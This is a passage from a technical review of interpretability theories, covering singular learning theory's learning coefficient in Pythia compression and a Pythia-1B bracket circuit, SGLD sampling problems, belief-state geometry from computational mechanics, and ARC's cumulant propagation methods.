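The architecture seems to matter more than it should under the theory. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that networks with one hidden layer and no attention learned every possible frequency in earlier experiments, whereas one-layer transformers learned far fewer. With a modulus of 113, learning every frequency would produce 56 circles, exactly enough for the predicted geometry. The task is the same in both cases, so the data source alone cannot determine how many dimensions a network uses.

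Computational mechanics does little to explain the delay, because it can describe a memorising network as well as one that has learned the rule.

### Prediction or redescription?

Experimenters discovered grokking without help from any of these theories. Watanabe's theory already implied that a Bayesian learner could jump between solutions as the amount of data grows, but grokking happens during repeated training on the same data. If we also assume that gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner, the theory predicts that the LLC should fall when the network generalises, and it does. The theory does not predict the LLC's earlier rise to a peak, and weight decay or a larger margin could explain the move to a generalising solution equally well.

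Counting the bits only redescribes the change, because it requires already knowing the rule. The compact proofs also came after researchers had found the circuit, although the bounds were not worthless, as they could have been.

Computational mechanics makes the most precise prediction, a geometry of 112 dimensions derived without looking at any network, but it appears to be wrong about the directions the transformer uses. A direct test would be to fit a linear probe, with a penalty on large weights, at several points in training, and then intervene on the directions it finds.

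## Which explanations hold up in large language models?

Singular learning theory has the most evidence from large language models. In models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the higher the LLC estimate, the less the model can be compressed, although both measures may largely reflect ordinary curvature. Computational mechanics has no prediction for natural text, because nobody knows the process that generates it. ARC's methods don't yet work on trained networks with a few hundred parameters. By comparison, sparse autoencoders were already extracting features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues.

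### The learning coefficient as a message length

Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle that the best model of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest message describing the data. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a model, then the data encoded with that model's probabilities. A more precise model takes longer to send but shortens the encoded data.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, worked out the cost of the first part for singular models. They proved that there is a two-part code whose length exceeds the ideal by

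λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded remainder,

where n is the number of examples and the ideal is the length if both sides already knew the true source. These are the same complexity terms as in Watanabe's free energy formula.

The sender and receiver share a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution the network can compute lies within a KL divergence of ε from one on the list. Each entry gets a code of length log(1/V), where V is the share of parameter space that computes something within ε of it. By the volume law, V shrinks as ε^λ near the true source, so the code there has length λ log(1/ε). With n examples, if ε is much larger than 1/n, the encoded data are too long. If ε is much smaller, the code for the distribution grows by more than the code for the data shrinks. Setting ε to about 1/n gives the distribution a code of length λ log n.

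Lau and colleagues' digit classifier, with 1.86 million parameters, 60,000 training examples and an estimated LLC of about 1,000, illustrates how much a low LLC could reduce the description length. The leading term is about 15,900 bits, compared with 14.8 million bits for a regular model of the same size. Under the compression bound given at the start, the smaller figure would guarantee an error rate within about 30 percentage points of the training error, while the larger would give no guarantee. This is only an illustration, because the LLC estimate is uncertain and the bounded remainder could be large.

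The theorem also assumes independent examples and a source that the network can reproduce exactly. Neither assumption holds for a language model trained on text, so Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection by experiment.

### Compressing Pythia

They used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. To compress a model, they rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values between −m and m, choosing m to keep the loss as low as possible. They then looked for the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5 nats. A rise of 0.5 nats is substantial, since it lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 39%.

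A less formal argument links this number to the LLC. Rounding d weights to a grid with spacing h places the network in a cell of volume h^d. If that volume may not exceed the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the trained one, the number of bits needed per weight is roughly

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

Models with a higher LLC should therefore need more bits. Urdshals and colleagues found this pattern in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Over a large part of training, the relationship was close to linear, with an R² of 0.98. Models with higher LLCs were also harder to compress by factorisation, which replaces weight matrices with products of smaller ones, but this relationship was weaker.

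The result is useful because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, and rounding provides a check on the estimates that doesn't involve Langevin sampling. But the linear fits leave out some checkpoints, and both quantities rose during training, so they could fit a straight line well even if neither affects the other.

The experiment also doesn't test the size of the predicted effect. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, and λ/d can't exceed 1/2, so the formula allows at most half a bit per weight, but even a grid with two values needs one bit. The formula applies to very small tolerances and leaves out constants that matter at 0.5. The paper also describes the relationship as linear in the number of values in one place and linear in the number of bits in another, but the formula is linear in the number of bits.

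A more basic problem is that rounding every weight to the same grid can't fully exploit free directions. Suppose two weights range between −1 and 1, and the average rise in loss can be at most one millionth.

| Loss | λ | Bits per weight from the formula | Bits per weight with even rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| u² (v is free) | 1/2 | 5.0 | 9.2 |

The free weight v needs no precision, but a shared grid gives it the same precision as u. A code that used no bits for v would achieve the saving.

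Rounding the weights to an evenly spaced grid with small spacing h raises the loss by about h²/24 times the trace of the Hessian, which measures total curvature. An LLC estimate can also depend mainly on total curvature if the pull towards the trained weights is strong compared with the loss. The two measurements could therefore agree because both reflect curvature. This explanation is also unproven, because the quadratic approximation may fail at a tolerance of 0.5 nats.

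### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) separated curvature from the rest of the LLC estimate. They also compared the geometry with a circuit they had found by other means in the billion-parameter version of Pythia.

The task was to close nested brackets of four types, up to 16 deep. After "( [", for example, the next closing bracket must be "]". Pythia-1B ranked the correct closing bracket first among all tokens at 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket came next. Most of its mistakes were opening brackets, which were usually also legal. Among just the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

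Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one feed-forward layer, which makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues set the output of each component to zero to measure how much the predictions depended on it. They then restored components one by one until they had recovered 80% of the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. With further tests, they assigned 26 components to five stages. The first stage encodes the current token, and the second updates a stack, or record of the open brackets. Later components retrieve the type of bracket that must close next, convert it into a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction.

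They checked this account on new sequences. Removing the 24 dimensions that encode the stack from the components that write it reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. The account is incomplete, because when they kept only the parts of the components' outputs that encode the variables they had identified, about 76% of the preference for the correct bracket remained.

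### Does the geometry follow the circuit?

If a component matters more to a model's predictions, changing its weights should probably affect those predictions more. Ji and colleagues tested this at all 154 released checkpoints. To measure a component's causal effect, they set its output to zero and calculated the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after.

The main geometric measure was the Fisher trace, half the sum of the diagonal entries of the component's Fisher information matrix. If random noise changes each weight by a small fraction r of its typical size, the average KL divergence between the original and perturbed predictions is about r² times the Fisher trace. This divergence is measured from the checkpoint's own predictions, so the checkpoint minimises it exactly even if training hasn't finished.

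For each component, they correlated the change in Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints with the change in causal effect. They controlled for changes in the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of components, with a median of 0.51. The median was 0.56 for the 26 circuit components and 0.49 for the other 118. Repeating the measurements with new inputs on 33 components gave similar results.

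However, most of this correlation did not come from the individual component. The correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own causal effect with the median effect across the model. The table compares the Fisher trace with two other measures.

| Geometric measure | Correlation with the component's own causal effect | Correlation with the model-wide median effect |
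|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Number of steep directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

A component's Fisher trace depends on the rest of the network as well as its own weights, so a component can become more sensitive without its weights changing. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models from neighbouring checkpoints in their sample to see where changes in the trace came from. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change. The layers before it, which determine its input, accounted for 35%, and the rest of the network, mostly the layers after it, for 44%.

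Sensitivity to scaling a component's output is specific to that component and follows its causal effect almost perfectly. But both measure the effect of scaling the output, with sensitivity using a tiny fractional change and the causal effect using a reduction to zero. The two are so similar that their agreement provides little support for singular learning theory.

The number of steep directions is closer to what the LLC is supposed to measure. Changes in this number had a median correlation with changes in causal effect of 0.47 for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit components becoming stronger along directions that the predictions already constrain.

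In one of their examples, a component outputs sθ plus noise with variance 1, where θ is a trained weight equal to 1. The LLC is 1/2 for every non-zero s, because there is one weight and the data determine it. But setting θ to zero changes the predictions by a KL divergence of s²/2. Increasing |s| can therefore make the component matter much more without changing its LLC.

Measuring components separately also misses cases where one component can stand in for another. In another of their examples, the function a + b − ab equals 1 when a = b = 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves it at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. Each weight has an LLC of 0 when the other stays fixed, while the pair has an LLC of 1/2. The eight attention heads in Pythia-1B's first layer behaved somewhat like this partway through training. At step 32,000, removing all eight together reduced the preference for the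 correct bracket by 2.80, while the reductions from removing each one separately totalled 0.078. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of the separate effects, but only 0.03 with the joint effect.

### How far the sampler moves the weights

Ji and colleagues also checked whether Langevin sampling stays near the trained network. They defined a region in which predictions hardly change. Inside it, the KL divergence from the original predictions is at most 0.02 nats, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and the weights move by no more than half their typical size.

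They ran plain SGLD on the whole model and on five components, each at four checkpoints, with two chains per case. None of the 48 chains ended inside the region, either with the settings of their own large survey or with the standard settings of the software researchers use to estimate LLCs. With the smaller of two standard step sizes, the weights typically ended about three times their usual size from their starting values. The median KL divergence was 1.56 nats.

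The added noise caused most of this movement. After s steps of size η, noise alone moves each weight by about √(ηs). For 160 steps of size 0.00001, that is about 0.04, several times the size of a typical weight in these components. The gradient was too weak to bring the weights back.

The damage was severe in the large survey, which used a much weaker loss term. For the whole model at the last checkpoint, the average loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56 nats, close to the 10.83 nats that would result from guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens. With the standard settings, the gradient instead gradually trained the model on the small batch of test sequences. The loss therefore fell below its starting value, and nearly all the LLC estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC.

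A stronger pull towards the trained weights would not solve the problem. To keep the weights within about 5% of their typical size, the localisation strength γ would have to be about 700,000. At that strength, the pull overwhelms the gradient, so the loss has almost no effect on how the chain moves around the trained weights. Ji and colleagues therefore drew random perturbations directly and kept only those inside the region.

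These results don't invalidate every earlier estimate, because Urdshals and colleagues used an adaptive sampler, while Ji and colleagues tested plain SGLD with only 5,475 scored positions. More data would strengthen the gradient relative to the noise. But repeated chains can agree even if the sampler has moved away from the solution, so researchers should also measure how much the predictions change.

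The same question matters for *Patterning in Practice*, which applies susceptibilities to a reward model with about nine billion parameters. A reward model scores another model's answers so that training can favour better ones. The study set γ to 50,000, far above the standard value of 100. In Pythia-1B, a pull of that strength would limit the weights' spread to about a fifth of their typical size. The reward model's weights may differ in scale, so its predictions would need to be checked separately.

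### What the LLC adds to Fisher information

Near a trained network, where the loss is roughly quadratic, the LLC estimate depends only on the eigenvalues μᵢ of the Fisher information matrix:

½ Σ sμᵢ/(1 + sμᵢ), with s = nβ/γ.

The setting s is the weight on the loss relative to the pull towards the trained solution. When s is small, the estimate is close to s times the Fisher trace. When s is large, each direction with a curvature well above 1/s contributes about 1/2, so the estimate depends mainly on how many of these steep directions there are. Two studies that report an LLC may therefore have measured different quantities if they used different values of s.

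In theory, the count should level off at the LLC as s increases. Ji and colleagues calculated the count for every component and found that it kept rising, about fourfold for each tenfold increase in s, because the curvatures had no clear gap between steep and flat. Even with perfect sampling, the measured LLC would have depended on the chosen scale.

Singular learning theory goes beyond Fisher information where the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic, as u⁴ does near zero. Ji and colleagues measured the share of the estimate that curvature did not explain. Within the region where predictions stay the same, the median share was 0.032% at s = 10,000, so the Fisher matrix accounts for almost all of the estimate at that scale.

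Outside the region, the non-quadratic part matters more. After controls, it had a median correlation of 0.50 with the standard SGLD estimates, while the Fisher trace had almost none. But the non-quadratic part didn't identify important components, and its correlation with causal effect was −0.24. The SGLD estimates rose as the model developed a readable record of the distance to the last open bracket, while none of the local measures followed that development. But changes in the estimates between neighbouring checkpoints hardly matched changes in the record, so the estimates can't pinpoint when it formed.

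This doesn't refute Watanabe's theory, in which λ describes the limit of unlimited data, where directions that are exactly flat to second order could still determine it. But the experiments that link the LLC to circuits use finite scales, where Pythia-1B shows very little beyond curvature.

The correspondence also weakened on ordinary text. At the last checkpoint, the rank correlation between the 144 components' LLC estimates and their causal effects was 0.64 on synthetic brackets. On brackets in natural contexts, it fell to 0.16, or −0.18 among attention heads alone. The natural sample had only 177 scored positions, and Ji and colleagues hadn't identified the circuit in natural contexts.

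The choice of units also made a large difference. The figures above come from perturbing each weight in proportion to its typical size. When Ji and colleagues perturbed all weights by the same absolute amount, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. These finite-scale estimates therefore depend on the units, although Lau and colleagues proved that the true LLC does not.

### Belief states without a known generator

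To look for belief geometry, researchers have to calculate the correct beliefs. For text, that would require a model of everything that influences what people write. They could instead fit a hidden Markov model to a collection of text, but failing to find its belief states in the network might only mean that the fitted model was wrong.

One alternative is to prompt a language model trained on text with sequences from a synthetic process, as *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* does. The researchers choose the process, so they can calculate the target exactly. The results described earlier suggest that language models can track hidden states inferred from a prompt, but they don't show what beliefs the models represent about ordinary text.

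Nested brackets are an intermediate case, because they occur in real computer code and follow an exact rule. We can compare the prediction of computational mechanics with the findings of Ji and colleagues, although their study was not designed to test it. With four types of bracket and a depth of up to 16, there are about 5.7 billion possible stacks of open brackets. Each stack leads to a different forecast, and no forecast is a mixture of the others. A complete linear belief geometry would therefore need about 5.7 billion dimensions, while Pythia-1B's residual stream has 2,048.

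The stack code that Ji and colleagues found uses 24 dimensions. It adds up a separate contribution from each place in the stack, which depends on whether a bracket occupies that place and which type it is. This resembles the separate beliefs that Shai and colleagues found in small transformers. Removing the code severely damaged the predictions, so the model depends on it. But Ji and colleagues had chosen this additive form in advance and didn't compare it with a joint code for several places. Deep stacks are also rare, so a model could ignore most of the 5.7 billion possible stacks without predicting much worse.

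The brackets also show why probes need an untrained network for comparison. In simpler sequences with two bracket types, a linear probe could read the current depth from an untrained Pythia-1B with an R² of 0.864. Depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, and a random network can preserve such a count. The distance to the last unmatched opening bracket was a better test of learning, because the probe's R² for it rose from 0.034 to 0.684 as the model trained.

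To make a testable prediction about text, computational mechanics would need to specify which parts of an enormous belief state a network of limited size should keep. A natural first assumption is that the network keeps the distinctions that most reduce its loss, but working these out requires knowing the statistical structure of the text.

### Memory is not ARC's main obstacle

ARC's cumulant propagation seems at first to need too much storage for large models. The largest version of GPT-3 has a residual stream of width 12,288, so a full table of its third-order cumulants would have 12,288³ entries, or about 1.9 trillion. At four bytes each, that is 7.4 terabytes.

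The factorised version in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* stores the same information in about n² numbers instead of n³, up to a constant factor. At width 12,288, n² is about 150 million numbers, or 0.6 gigabytes. At GPT-3's feed-forward width of 49,152, it is about 2.4 billion. Modern hardware can handle these sizes even if the constant factor is fairly large.

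Greater width should also make random networks easier for the method. A random MLP with 96 hidden layers of width 12,288 has a depth-to-width ratio of 1/128, half the ratio in the second phase of ARC's contest. With cumulants up to the third order, ARC's conjectured limit on the error is therefore one-eighth of the limit for the networks in that phase.

Trained weights are a greater obstacle than memory. ARC's 432-parameter network has only 16 hidden units, so a full table of its third-order cumulants would have 4,096 entries, and a fourth-order table 65,536. ARC still can't estimate that network's accuracy from its weights as well as sampling can.

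The two obstacles are connected, because a trained network may need higher orders. The factorised fourth-order table takes about n³ numbers, which brings the total back to 1.9 trillion at width 12,288. An estimator for a large language model would also have to handle attention, which multiplies activations together, and would need a mathematical description of the inputs. ARC's examples of suitable settings are board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments, where researchers can specify exactly how the inputs are generated.

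### Scale and cost

The computation needed to apply singular learning theory depends mainly on how many components and checkpoints researchers measure. In Ji and colleagues' SGLD survey, one estimate for the whole model took 420 steps, each on about a thousand tokens. The full survey took about 16 million steps to cover two bracket tasks, every component and layer, and all 154 checkpoints. Their more careful local measurements needed about 4.3 million multiplications of a vector by a curvature matrix, each using 16,384 tokens.

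Reading belief states from recorded activations needs only a linear regression, which is cheap, but calculating the correct beliefs may be impossible.

| Theory and test | Largest model | Prediction | Independent check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory, compression | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | A higher LLC leaves less room for compression | Loss after rounding the weights | Sampling and repeated rounding at each checkpoint |
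| Singular learning theory, circuits | Pythia-1B, 1 billion parameters | Local geometry changes along with causal effects | Effects of removing components, and a 26-component circuit | About 4.3 million curvature calculations |
| Computational mechanics | Ready-made language models with synthetic prompts | Activations encode beliefs about the process in the prompt | Exact beliefs calculated from the process | One regression per test, once the beliefs are known |
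| ARC, random weights | Four hidden layers of width 256, about 330,000 weights | Average output | About 17 billion samples per network | Usually 10 to 100 times less arithmetic than sampling |
| ARC, trained weights | Recurrent network, 432 parameters | No adequate estimate of accuracy yet | Accuracy measured by sampling | Analysis by hand |
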